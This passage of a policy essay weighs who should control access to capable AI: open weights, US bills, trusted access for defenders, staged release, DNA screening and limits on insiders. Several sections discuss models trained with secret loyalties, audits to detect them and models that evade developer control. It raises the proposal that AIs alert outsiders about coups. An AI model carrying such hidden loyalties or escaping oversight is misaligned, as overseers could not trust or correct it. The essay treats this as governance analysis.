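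Voters have even less control over a company. Zuckerberg says that no single person should decide how to deploy superintelligence, and that the chief executives of all the leading developers have extensive authority over releases. He is giving Meta's independent directors the power to approve its safety criteria and check whether each model meets them. That is better than no check, but Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who disagree with him.

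### Does wide release help repressive governments?

If a developer publishes a model's weights to limit the power of governments, the governments can download them too. That would matter most to a government that can't build a good model itself. Mali's surveillance platform already runs on a local model, so downloading a better one could make the platform more effective without any company's permission.

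Repressive governments may also gain more from the same model than their citizens do. An interior ministry can combine it with phone records, identity databases and the power to arrest people. A dissident can use it to translate leaflets or find flaws in the government's claims, but not to monitor the ministry.

Amodei fears authoritarian governments more than any other misuser, but he does not think wide release is the main danger from them. In July he wrote that whether a model has open weights is "irrelevant" to this threat, since the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army and security ministry. He therefore favours limiting China's access to chips and stopping large distillation campaigns, and opposes a ban on open models.

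Amodei is right about China, which has strong AI companies of its own, but his reasoning applies less well to Mali. Open weights matter little to a government that can train a leading model, but they can make a large difference to a poorer one. However, they also help the poorer country's hospitals, journalists and businesses.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* raises a different objection to Anthropic's position. It argues that a company with US defence customers must object only to the wrong government having capable AI. That is a reasonable position, but Americans who distrust their own government will want to know why that government counts as safe.

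### What can citizens do without large computers?

Amodei's other reply is that open weights do little to spread power, because people need computers to use them. He thinks releasing weights shifts power somewhat towards whoever has the most chips, roughly the leading AI companies and perhaps the hardware makers. His company benefits from people believing this, but some independent research supports him.

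Ordinary software is a poor guide to whether open AI would spread power, because anyone with a laptop can run most free programs. *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed* (Nature, 2024) argues that people often misapply ideas from free software to AI and overlook how concentrated the industry is. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) similarly finds that openness alone does not distribute power, because some people have much more computing capacity, data and expertise than others. It cites research showing that closed models account for 80% of use and 95% of revenue, even though open models cost much less to deploy.

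The computing gap may matter less over time. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that organisations in poorer countries can already run smaller open models on ordinary servers. It cites an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, which found that the price of a given level of performance on mid-range benchmarks was falling roughly 40-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 this year would cost $25 next year. But governments and large companies benefit from falling prices too, and can use the savings to run far more copies of a better model.

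Zuckerberg relies on the same inequality when he argues that wide access is safe. He expects the police and the army to keep criminals in check partly because their greater computing power will let them get more out of the same models. If he is right, a government could use the same advantage against its citizens, because wide access that leaves the authorities far ahead of dangerous people also leaves them far ahead of everyone else.

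Open weights can still give people some independence. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online forum for people who run models on their own computers, found that users valued working offline, keeping their data private and avoiding silent updates. The study calls this "autonomy under constraint", because the models were hard to set up and often worse than commercial ones. Someone running their own copy of a model would at least have avoided Anthropic's hidden switch to a weaker one, but would not have gained enough power to stop a coup.

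Open models can also serve as a backup. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* reports that one helped Hugging Face work out how OpenAI's models had broken in. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), a coalition of 235 companies, including Nvidia and Amazon, warned in a July letter that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. Nvidia and Amazon have a financial interest in open models, because they sell the chips and computing services that run them, but the Hugging Face example supports their point.

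### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Critics who fear concentrated power usually assume that society can survive giving everyone the same tools. Bostrom (2019), in *The vulnerable world hypothesis*, considers technologies that could destabilise civilisation if they were widely available, such as home biology kits that let almost anyone with basic training kill millions of people.

The hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless society changes in certain ways. At present, governments can't stop every individual from carrying out a secret plan, and no world authority can reliably control governments. People also have very different motives, and a few might want to destroy everything. Bostrom calls this the "semi-anarchic default condition". He does not claim the hypothesis is true.

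He describes several ways for a world to be vulnerable, and two of them matter most here. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (by Bostrom)*, a forum post that reproduces his definitions, gives their nicknames:

- **"Easy nukes":** A technology is so destructive and easy to use that a few individuals who want to devastate civilisation will almost certainly manage it.
- **"Safe first strike":** Powerful actors, such as states, can devastate civilisation and have reason to do so, perhaps because whoever attacks first gains a decisive advantage.

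In an "easy nukes" world, ordinary policing would not be enough. If one person in a million wanted to destroy civilisation, that would be 8,300 people out of 8.3 billion. Even if the police stopped 99.9% of them, about eight would get through. Bostrom therefore considers a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that monitors them and "freedom officers" can step in. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom’s new paper)*, a reader's response, treats this as an extreme hypothetical but predicts that people will report it as a recommendation.

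Watching individuals would do little to prevent catastrophe in a "safe first strike" world, where the danger comes from governments. Governments would need a way to stop each other from attacking, such as an international authority or an agreement that each side can verify. A surveillance system might make things worse by giving one government more control over its population without removing its reasons for war.

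The two worlds therefore need different remedies, and a remedy for the first could create a dangerous gatekeeper. Someone worried about terrorists doesn't have to support universal surveillance, because restricting dangerous knowledge or materials might prevent an "easy nukes" world from arising, with far less intrusion. But Howard's point about personal computers still applies. If small groups could train dangerous models at home, a government would have to monitor a great many people to enforce the restriction.

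A comment on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* quotes Bostrom as writing that the strength of his case for surveillance is "roughly proportional" to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson writes that he has yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. He also warns against basing policy on very unlikely extremes.

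*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* adds that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. That is reassuring while causing one is difficult, because those few probably won't have the skills, but it would be much less reassuring if the technology were easy to use. The evidence so far does not show that AI has made mass killing easy for novices, so it supports restricting a few dangerous capabilities much better than it supports monitoring everyone.

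### Who has killed the most people?

Governments have killed far more people than terrorists have, which seems to support those who fear gatekeepers. The University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database, which starts in 1970, records more than 40,000 deaths in 2014, its deadliest year. At that rate, terrorism would kill about two million people in fifty years.

Wars have killed many more. The two world wars probably killed over 70 million people. Most wars since 1945 have been within states, and some of those were also very destructive. The International Rescue Committee estimated that war and its effects killed 5.4 million people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo between 1998 and 2007, mostly through disease and hunger. Researchers at the Human Security Report Project thought this estimate was much too high because it assumed too low a death rate before the war.

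Governments have also killed huge numbers of civilians outside combat. The political scientist R. J. Rummel put the total for the twentieth century at 262 million, though the figure is very uncertain. He raised it from an earlier estimate of 174 million by adding 38 million deaths from the famine in Mao's China, which he had come to see as deliberate, and 50 million from colonial rule. Critics argue that his sources were uneven in quality and that some of his estimates are far too high. But even a quarter of his total would be more than 65 million people, so these disputes do not change the broad comparison with terrorism.

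These categories overlap, so adding the totals together would count some deaths twice. The Holocaust was mass murder by a government, but its victims also appear in most counts of deaths in the Second World War. An attack by Islamic State in Iraq may count both as terrorism and as part of a civil war.

We also can't predict from past totals how many people each kind of actor will kill with AI. Terrorists have killed relatively few people partly because they lacked the means, which AI might supply. A few extreme events account for most of the deaths on record, so averages can mislead. Someone in 1913 who used the average death toll of the previous 50 years to predict the next 50 would have badly underestimated it. A single engineered pandemic could kill more people than all terrorist attacks since 1970.

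The record may also be misleading about gatekeepers, because Rummel's total covers every government, including Stalin's and Mao's, whereas a restriction gives power to a particular government or company. Rummel found that democracies killed far fewer of their own citizens than dictatorships did, so an American regulator is probably much less dangerous than the average suggests. But AI could replace some of the people who might have refused to take part in killing. The totals also include killing that governments managed without AI, so judging a restriction requires estimating how much it changes the danger from each actor.

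### Weighing the risks with invented numbers

One way to compare these changes is to multiply the chance of each catastrophe by the number of people it would kill. *Civilizational vulnerabilities* suggests adding up expected harms in this way for different dangerous technologies. The following example uses invented numbers to do this for three misusers.

| Possible misuser | Yearly chance without restriction | Yearly chance with restriction | Deaths in a catastrophe | Effect on expected deaths per year |
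| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extremists | 0.5% | 0.1% | 1 million | 4,000 fewer |
| Rival state | 1.0% | 0.95% | 2 million | 1,000 fewer |
| Gatekeeper | 0.1% | 0.2% | 5 million | 5,000 more |

The restriction cuts the extremists' chance of causing a catastrophe by 0.4 percentage points, which averts 4,000 expected deaths because that catastrophe would kill a million people. The rival state has other ways to get AI, so its chance barely falls, but this still averts 1,000 expected deaths because its catastrophe would be larger. The gatekeeper's chance rises by only 0.1 percentage points, but its catastrophe would be the largest, so this adds 5,000 expected deaths and cancels out the 5,000 averted.

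The total stays at 30,000 expected deaths a year, but the gatekeeper's share of them rises from a sixth to a third. A government that counted only attacks by outsiders would think the restriction was saving 5,000 lives a year.

If better oversight halves the increase in the gatekeeper's yearly risk, so that it rises from 0.1% to 0.15%, the restriction adds 2,500 expected deaths instead of 5,000 and prevents 2,500 on balance. In this example, better oversight prevents more deaths than removing the remaining risk from extremists, which would prevent another 1,000.

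The restriction might also stop working partway through the year. If open models catch up after six months, as Lambert's lower estimate implies, the restriction averts only 2,500 deaths from outsiders. If the gatekeeper also stays more dangerous for the whole year, the restriction still adds 5,000 deaths, a net increase of 2,500.

That last result assumes that the gatekeeper's extra power outlasts the restriction. If the power came only from having a better hacking model than everyone else, it might disappear when others got a similar one, and the net effect would again be zero. But a government that had built a surveillance system to enforce the restriction could keep using it afterwards. Stimson's worry about short-lived restrictions therefore applies most to those that create lasting powers, and less to a company that holds back one model for a few months while others repair their software.

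Nobody can estimate these chances precisely enough to settle a real dispute. The restriction does good if the gatekeeper's chance rises to 0.15% but no good if it rises to 0.2%, and no evidence could distinguish between the two. The example is more useful for showing which assumptions matter. Supporters of the restriction have to argue that it holds outsiders back or that the gatekeeper will stay under control. Opponents can't just point out that governments have killed more people than terrorists, because the restriction may hardly change what the government does.

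### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation treats each catastrophe as a single event, but some could be permanent. Suppose that one in five of the gatekeeper's catastrophes led to a dictatorship that nobody could remove and that killed another 10 million people over the following decades. The average death toll would rise from 5 million to 7 million. The gatekeeper would then add 7,000 expected deaths a year, and the restriction that seemed to break even would cause 2,000 more expected deaths a year than it prevented.

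The risk of permanent harm can also be a reason to restrict access, because civilisation might never recover from a bad enough engineered pandemic. Release and restriction can both be permanent mistakes, since a developer can't recall weights after releasing them, and people who gain power from a restriction may refuse to give it up. A restriction is in principle easier to reverse than a release, but only if the gatekeeper is willing to lift it or somebody else can force it to.

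The example also leaves out what people lose when they can't use a model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* lists some of the benefits of releasing weights, including more competition, access for developing countries and a wider range of people who can influence how society governs AI. It adds that these benefits don't settle whether a developer should release any particular model. But some of them could change the example's result. If the restriction slowed medical research enough that 1,000 more people died each year, it would do net harm instead of breaking even.

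The three risks also affect each other. Howard fears that a struggle over the most powerful models could lead to disaster. If a gatekeeper has much better AI than a rival state, the rival may become more willing to steal it or attack. The rival's chance of causing a catastrophe could then rise, although the example assumes that it falls. But the gatekeeper might also use its head start to fix weaknesses, making attacks by extremists and the rival less likely to succeed.

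Finally, the calculation counts only deaths, so it would show no harm if a government used its exclusive access to AI to read everyone's messages, ruin its critics' careers and win every election without killing anybody.

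## Who should control capable systems, given all three kinds of misuser?

A measure that stops extremists can strengthen the people who run it. Anyone choosing how to control AI should therefore ask how well each arrangement protects against misuse by extremists, foreign states and people in power at home. No available arrangement deals with all three, so in practice they have to choose which ones to combine.

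### Should the companies decide?

AI companies make most decisions about access themselves. OpenAI's action plan *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) lists what the company can do if a model proves more dangerous than expected after release: block more requests, cut a customer's quota, make users prove their identity again or withdraw access altogether. A company can do these things within hours, while a regulator might need months. This speed is especially useful against extremists who depend on commercial chatbots.

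However, the companies do not all apply the same standards. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that one company may consider a model too dangerous to publish while another freely releases a similar one after little testing. Extremists can therefore get access through whichever developer is least careful.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence research institute RUSI, argues that companies without a common standard for access have to negotiate alone with their own government, which makes them easier to pressure. A shared standard would not remove the pressure, but a government that wanted special treatment would have to ask one company to break a rule that all the others follow.

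Company control of access protects least against misuse by the company's own leaders, who write the rules and can change them. In a September letter to the US Senate, the American advocacy group ARI (2026) and other organisations argued that the government should set binding safety standards. They said voluntary openness goes only as far as companies allow, and asked for mandatory independent audits.

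### What would the three bills in Congress do?

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals from members of Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original July version, which gave larger developers heavier duties and set national standards so that companies would not face different rules in each state. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, contains no binding federal safety standards, and relies on independent organisations to check the companies.

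Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, requiring companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. It would also use independent organisations for testing. In September, Schiff had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas for regulation (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

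The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require "meaningful human oversight" of the company's research.

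Any of these laws would do more to keep capable systems from extremists than company policies can, because it would cover careless American developers as well as careful ones. But none could stop a Chinese company from publishing a dangerous model's weights. Limits on how fast models improve might even help a rival state catch up, unless that state accepted similar limits.

The SAFE AI Act would also make it harder for an AI company's chief executive to misuse a model in secret. Evaluators would see the company's strongest systems before the public did, and the act's human oversight rule could keep people involved in research that AI might otherwise do alone. A chief executive who wanted to give a model a secret loyalty would have to get past those people. But the evaluators would work for the executive branch, so a president might learn about a powerful new capability before Congress or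 the courts did. Congress could reduce that advantage by requiring evaluators to report to members of both parties at the same time.

All three bills regulate developers. Hashim and colleagues describe nothing in them that would limit the government's own use of AI, so a law of this kind would not resolve the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

### How easily should a government be able to block a model?

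A power to block models can protect the public, but a president can also use it against a company that refuses a request. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the SAFE AI Act would include due process and "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. That would improve on the informal licensing of 2026, which had no published criteria.

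Anthropic wants much tighter limits on this power. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the company has shown lawmakers a draft bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Registered evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk. AI companies could pay these evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results.

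The casualty figure is fairly low, but "imminent" is a demanding condition. If a model could guide a small group through two years of work on a pathogen, a court might agree that the danger was real and still rule that it was not imminent. The draft's three causes also leave out surveillance and political manipulation. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it may make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now.

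Anthropic has a commercial interest in limiting a regulator's power to block its releases, but a narrow power also benefits the public because it is harder for a government to abuse. One option is to give the regulator broad powers to inspect models but narrower powers to block them. The regulator would have to publish its reasons for blocking a model when it could do so safely, and an emergency order would lapse after a few weeks unless a court renewed it.

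State laws provide another check, because a president does not control the officials who enforce them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These laws would matter most if a federal regulator stopped enforcing its own rules against companies the president favoured, but they would do little to limit the federal government's own use of AI.

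Any federal law may also take effect late. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not start for 18 months. The government would therefore have the powers it could most easily abuse well before most of the Act's other measures were in place.

### Can companies give dangerous tools to defenders first?

Limiting access to vetted users works especially well for hacking tools, because a model that finds a flaw in a program can also help the program's maker fix it.

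Researchers have proposed "differential access", which means choosing users according to how much they could do for everyone's defence. A developer would promote wide use of low-risk tools, manage access to riskier ones through identity checks and monitoring, and deny the most dangerous ones to all but a few defenders. The choice would depend on the danger of the model, the importance of each defender and whether that defender could keep the model secure. A company whose software runs on millions of computers would have high priority. A small hospital also needs protection but may have nobody who can guard a powerful model, so a security firm could use the model on its behalf. With the most dangerous models, the developer could attack its customers' systems itself, with their permission, and send them only a list of weaknesses.

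Anthropic's Project Glasswing began near the restrictive end of this range, but in June Anthropic gave more organisations access to Mythos. RUSI interprets this partly as an attempt to make amends with European organisations.

OpenAI wants to give a much larger group access. In its April plan, it argued against limiting such models to a very small number of partners, because criminals will use whatever tools they can get while most defenders wait. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme has several tiers, for users ranging from people who want to secure their own code to organisations that protect many others. Users of more powerful or permissive models face stricter vetting and monitoring. OpenAI plans to reach small hospitals, school districts and water utilities through security companies and other intermediaries. It was criticising an approach that its main competitor had just taken, but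 its point about small organisations is a good one, because a water utility left out of Project Glasswing still has to defend itself.

Foreign agents are harder to keep out, however, when more organisations have access. Suppose, with invented figures, that each vetted organisation has a 0.5% chance each year of giving access to a foreign agent. The chance that at least one does so is about 22% with 50 organisations and more than 99% with 1,000. A company can prepare for this by keeping the model on its own computers, recording what users do and closing suspicious accounts. The agent might then get a few days' use of the model but not a permanent copy.

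Extremists would probably struggle to pass vetting, but foreign states could recruit an employee of an approved company or apply through a respectable institute. Trusted access therefore gives defenders a head start against states but does not keep those states out completely.

### Who counts as a trusted user?

Trusted access protects least against misuse by the home government, which is usually one of the trusted users. OpenAI's plan expands the programme to federal, state and local agencies, including those with national security missions. An agency can use the same AI capability to repair a hospital's network or to break into a journalist's phone.

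RUSI objects less to tiers of access than to the lack of accountability for them. It asks who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, and what people can do if they are denied access. The American executive order of June 2026 uses a classified threshold to decide which models the government may ask to see before release. The European Union's AI Office can also demand access to a model, but its powers come from a published law, so companies and citizens can at least read what it may do.

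A list of trusted defenders should include courts, newspapers and opposition parties, since an abusive government might want to hack them and would have little reason to add them. Forethought recommends that several groups monitor how defenders use hacking tools, so that no defender secretly exploits a flaw it is supposed to repair.

Denying allies access to a closed model can also increase demand for models that no company can monitor. The June export-control order covered every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. RUSI warns that such decisions encourage other countries to rely on open-weight models, many of them Chinese, and notes that Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. OpenAI says it wants to extend its programme to democratic allies, but after the June order those allies have reason to doubt that an American company can promise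 lasting access.

A head start also has to end. A developer could set a date for reviewing each restriction and publicly explain any decision to extend it, so that a temporary precaution doesn't become permanent because nobody reconsidered it. The date would also put pressure on defenders to finish their repairs in time. RUSI adds that attention to the most advanced models can distract from basic protections, such as secure logins and training against fraudulent emails, which help against attackers using any model.

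### Should developers release weights in stages?

Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of openness instead of a simple choice between open and closed models. A developer would release more of a model only as evidence shows that the risks are manageable. It might first offer the model through its own service, then give the weights to vetted researchers, and publish them only if testing went well.

The tests would have to cover versions of the model without its safeguards, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove them. Özcan and colleagues note that users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they retrain a model, and that standard tests may miss the change. Licence terms are a poor substitute for testing. Meta's licence banned military use of its Llama models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway.

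A single rule for all open models would make little sense. Among the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025, some were about 400 times larger than others. Size is only a rough guide to capability, but a small model that sorts customer complaints does not need the same tests as one that might help design a virus.

Staged release delays extremists and poorer repressive governments, but it does much less to delay states with strong AI companies of their own. It is one of the better arrangements for limiting power at home, provided the final stage happens. If a company can always ask for one more test, it can keep the model to itself indefinitely.

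Releasing a model's weights should have to meet a stricter standard than offering access through a company's service, because nobody can reverse a release. A company that considers a model too dangerous for the public should also explain why its own staff can use it safely, especially if they are using it to build a stronger one.

Nobody can enforce these stages worldwide. Developers who follow the European code of practice test their models before release, but the code is voluntary. A developer elsewhere can ignore it, and one release is enough to make everyone else's precautions ineffective.

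### Can physical controls work whatever AI someone used?

Someone who wants to make a virus from its genetic sequence needs DNA as well as instructions. Laboratories usually order custom DNA from specialist suppliers. A supplier can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. It can refuse orders that look suspicious and alert the authorities.

Screening works the same way whether the customer learned from Claude, an altered open-weight model or a university course, so it can stop a terrorist even after AI safeguards have failed. It also gives the police some time, since making a biological weapon takes much longer than messaging a chatbot.

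Attackers might look for a DNA supplier that does not screen its orders, or divide an order among several suppliers. A government can make both harder by requiring every supplier to screen and helping suppliers compare suspicious orders. Laboratories can also buy machines that make DNA on site, so manufacturers would need to build similar checks into them. AI may make screening harder by designing dangerous sequences that do not closely resemble known ones, so suppliers have to keep improving their software.

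DNA screening would hardly hinder a state weapons programme, which can make its own DNA. But it gives the home government very little new power, because officials learn who tried to buy parts of a pathogen without having to read anyone's conversations with a chatbot. That makes screening much less dangerous than most measures against terrorism. The same approach can work for the ingredients of chemical weapons and explosives.

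It does not work for hacking, which needs no unusual materials and can take minutes. Surveillance, however, depends on data, which others can withhold. The Malian platform needed call records from the country's three mobile networks. A network that releases records only after checking a court order limits the police, whatever model they use to analyse the records. A government can change the law or intimidate the networks, but it then has to confront courts and companies instead of asking a consultant to delete a few lines of code.

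### How can anyone limit the gatekeeper?

Some of the most useful controls apply to people who already have access. Forethought recommends that AI companies keep records of how their staff use models and review those records later for suspicious patterns. A question about a general's schedule may look innocent on its own, but suspicious if the same executive has also asked about emergency powers and the security of a television station. Reviewers would need to know each person's job, since a company's security team has good reasons to ask strange questions.

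No one person should be able to retrain a powerful model or remove its safeguards. Forethought suggests giving different teams control over different stages of development and having several people check the code. Staff could also take a digital fingerprint of the finished model, a short code calculated from its weights, and store copies in several places. If someone later changed the weights, the fingerprint would no longer match. This check would not detect a secret loyalty that was in the model before the fingerprint was taken.

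Auditors looking for secret loyalties need to examine the model's internal workings, its training data and preferably the code and its change history. Someone who can only ask the model questions may see only the behaviour its trainer wanted them to see. The White House has begun to push for outside checks, and Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force gave leading developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. But a general safety audit may not look for secret loyalties, and auditors who answer to the White House are unlikely to be much of a check on the president.

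Disclosure would let more people notice a dangerous concentration of power. Forethought wants companies to tell employees, regulators and legislators from all major parties what their strongest models can do, including models they use only internally. It also wants disclosure of who is using the most computing power, and for what. The public would get a version without dangerous details. Anthropic's safety policy already recommends controls on insiders, including the chief executive, but outsiders can judge such controls only if they know what the executive could do without them.

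Developers can also train a model to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, lists a few things Claude must never do, including helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy. The constitution asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such a takeover has traditionally needed, and to refuse even if Anthropic makes the request. In less extreme cases, Claude should consider whether the people gaining power are using a fair process, are still accountable to courts or voters, and are acting openly.

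This rule is meant to restore the kind of refusal that automation removes, such as a soldier's decision not to fire on a crowd. But it covers Anthropic's general-access models, so a version for a government may follow different rules. Applying it also requires judgement, because in a disputed election both sides may tell the model that they are defending the constitution. A model that refuses too readily could obstruct a lawful government, while one that trusts whoever gives the orders would offer no protection. Refusing is safer than acting against the user, because other people can still do the work if the model was wrong to refuse. Forethought goes further and suggests that AI systems should alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup. Such alerts could be valuable, but a false one might start a crisis.

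Governments can reduce their dependence on any one developer by buying military AI from several. If one company's model had a secret loyalty, the other models might detect it or at least not share it. Armies could also divide command of their AI systems so that nobody controls enough of them to take power.

The table lists who would enforce each limit and how a government might get around it.

| Limit | Who would enforce it | Could a government override it? |
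| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules and logs for internal use | Company security staff, with outside auditors if they can see the logs | Yes, by exempting classified work or keeping the logs secret |
| No single person in control | The company's board and staff; military law in the armed forces | Yes, by taking over the company or changing the chain of command, though many people would notice |
| Audits for secret loyalties | Independent auditors, and a regulator if the law requires audits | Partly: it could refuse auditors security clearances |
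| Disclosure of capabilities | Regulators, legislators and whistleblowers | Partly: it could classify the information, but not make informed legislators forget it |
| Training to refuse power grabs | The developer | Yes, by demanding or building a version without the rule |
| Several suppliers | Legislators, through laws on government purchasing | Yes, if the law allows emergency exemptions |

A determined government could therefore override most of these limits. Forethought accepts this but thinks they would still help. To remove them, a leader may need the cooperation of a court, a legislature or a company, and each refusal or leak gives opponents time to respond. Some leaders might never attempt a coup if no easy opportunity arose. Leaders also have a selfish reason to adopt limits early, since they can't be sure they will still be in charge when AI makes a takeover possible.

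Limits are easier to establish before a crisis. They should also take little effort to follow, because a leader can easily justify removing a safeguard that slows everyone's work. An automatic log may last longer than a rule requiring three signatures for each experiment.

### What could other countries do?

On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Nearly every national arrangement is weaker because developers in other countries may not follow it, and international rules could address this. Standards for releasing model weights and screening DNA would do much more to hinder extremists if the United States and China both enforced them.

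States are less likely to agree on what they themselves may do with AI. They would have to accept limits on their own armies and intelligence services and let outsiders check them, which many would refuse to do. Repressive governments would also have a say in a global body and might try to define criticism of themselves as misuse, so it would be safer to start with a few specific dangers than with "harmful content" in general.

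Smaller agreements could also divide power. Forethought mentions the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which the United States and Britain promised not to use atomic bombs against other countries without each other's consent. Allies that help develop an AI system could ask for a similar veto over its most dangerous uses. The veto would be effective only if the allies controlled something the project needed, such as chips or data centres, because a written promise alone would not stop a government that had the model on its own computers.

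RUSI's concern about who decides access applies here too. If a few governments agreed in secret on who could use the best models, they might restrain one another while giving everyone else no say in the decision. An international body would therefore need published rules and a way to appeal.

### Different capabilities need different gatekeepers

Forethought compares the danger of a coup, which is greatest when one person or group has sole access to a capability, with the danger of the capability spreading to terrorists or hostile states, which is greatest when everyone has access. Sharing access among several trusted groups that monitor each other can keep both dangers fairly low. Giving access to nobody works only if nobody can get around the safeguards, because the first person who did would have sole access.

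How widely access should be shared depends on the capability. Companies can refuse almost everyone detailed help with making pathogens, while governments screen DNA orders in case the refusals fail. Defenders should get access to hacking capabilities first, and access should widen after they have had time to fix vulnerabilities. Several government bodies should oversee military AI. A company's staff and auditors should have access to the AI it uses for research, so that its leaders can't secretly use it to make AI systems loyal to them.

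Political strategy calls for almost the opposite approach from the one for pathogens. A model that can find gaps in a constitution or plan a campaign is most dangerous when only one side has it. Forethought recommends sharing such capabilities widely or, if public release would be too risky, with all political parties and several other groups. For surveillance, access to the data and the need for court approval matter more than access to the model.

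Abilities can't always be separated this way, because one general-purpose model may have all of them, and a company can't reliably block only the dangerous ones after publishing the weights. A model with one very dangerous ability may have to stay closed even though wide access to its other abilities would be good for democracy. In that case, the company could offer the safer abilities to everyone, including critics of the government, through its own service, under terms that it can't change in secret.

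Some remedies for one risk also worsen another. Buying from several suppliers protects a government against one company's secret loyalties, but it lets the government replace any company that refuses an order, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic, and gives foreign spies more companies to steal from. Merging the companies' projects would make theft harder but a coup easier. A government that adopts a measure should therefore also plan for the risk in the last column of the table.

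| Arrangement | Extremists | Foreign states | People in power at home | Risk it can worsen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company gatekeeping | Good against users of commercial models | Delays some; gives warning | Weak, especially against the company's own leaders | Unaccountable power for executives |
| Government licensing | Good if it covers every domestic developer | Weak against foreign developers | Can check executives but not the government | Political punishment of companies |
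| Trusted access for defenders | Good while open models lag behind | Gives defenders time | Weak if agencies are trusted users | Exclusive access for a small circle |
| Staged release of weights | Delays them | Delays poorer states most | Good if full release eventually follows | Permanent spread after a mistaken release |
| Physical chokepoints | Strong for biological and chemical weapons | Weak | Little effect, except where courts control data | Few new risks; some delay to research |
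| Limits on the gatekeeper | Little direct effect | Some help against spies and infiltrators | The most direct protection, but a government may override it | Slower defensive work in an emergency |
| International oversight | Good if the main AI powers enforce it | Depends on inspection | Some outside pressure | Censorship or secret deals between governments |
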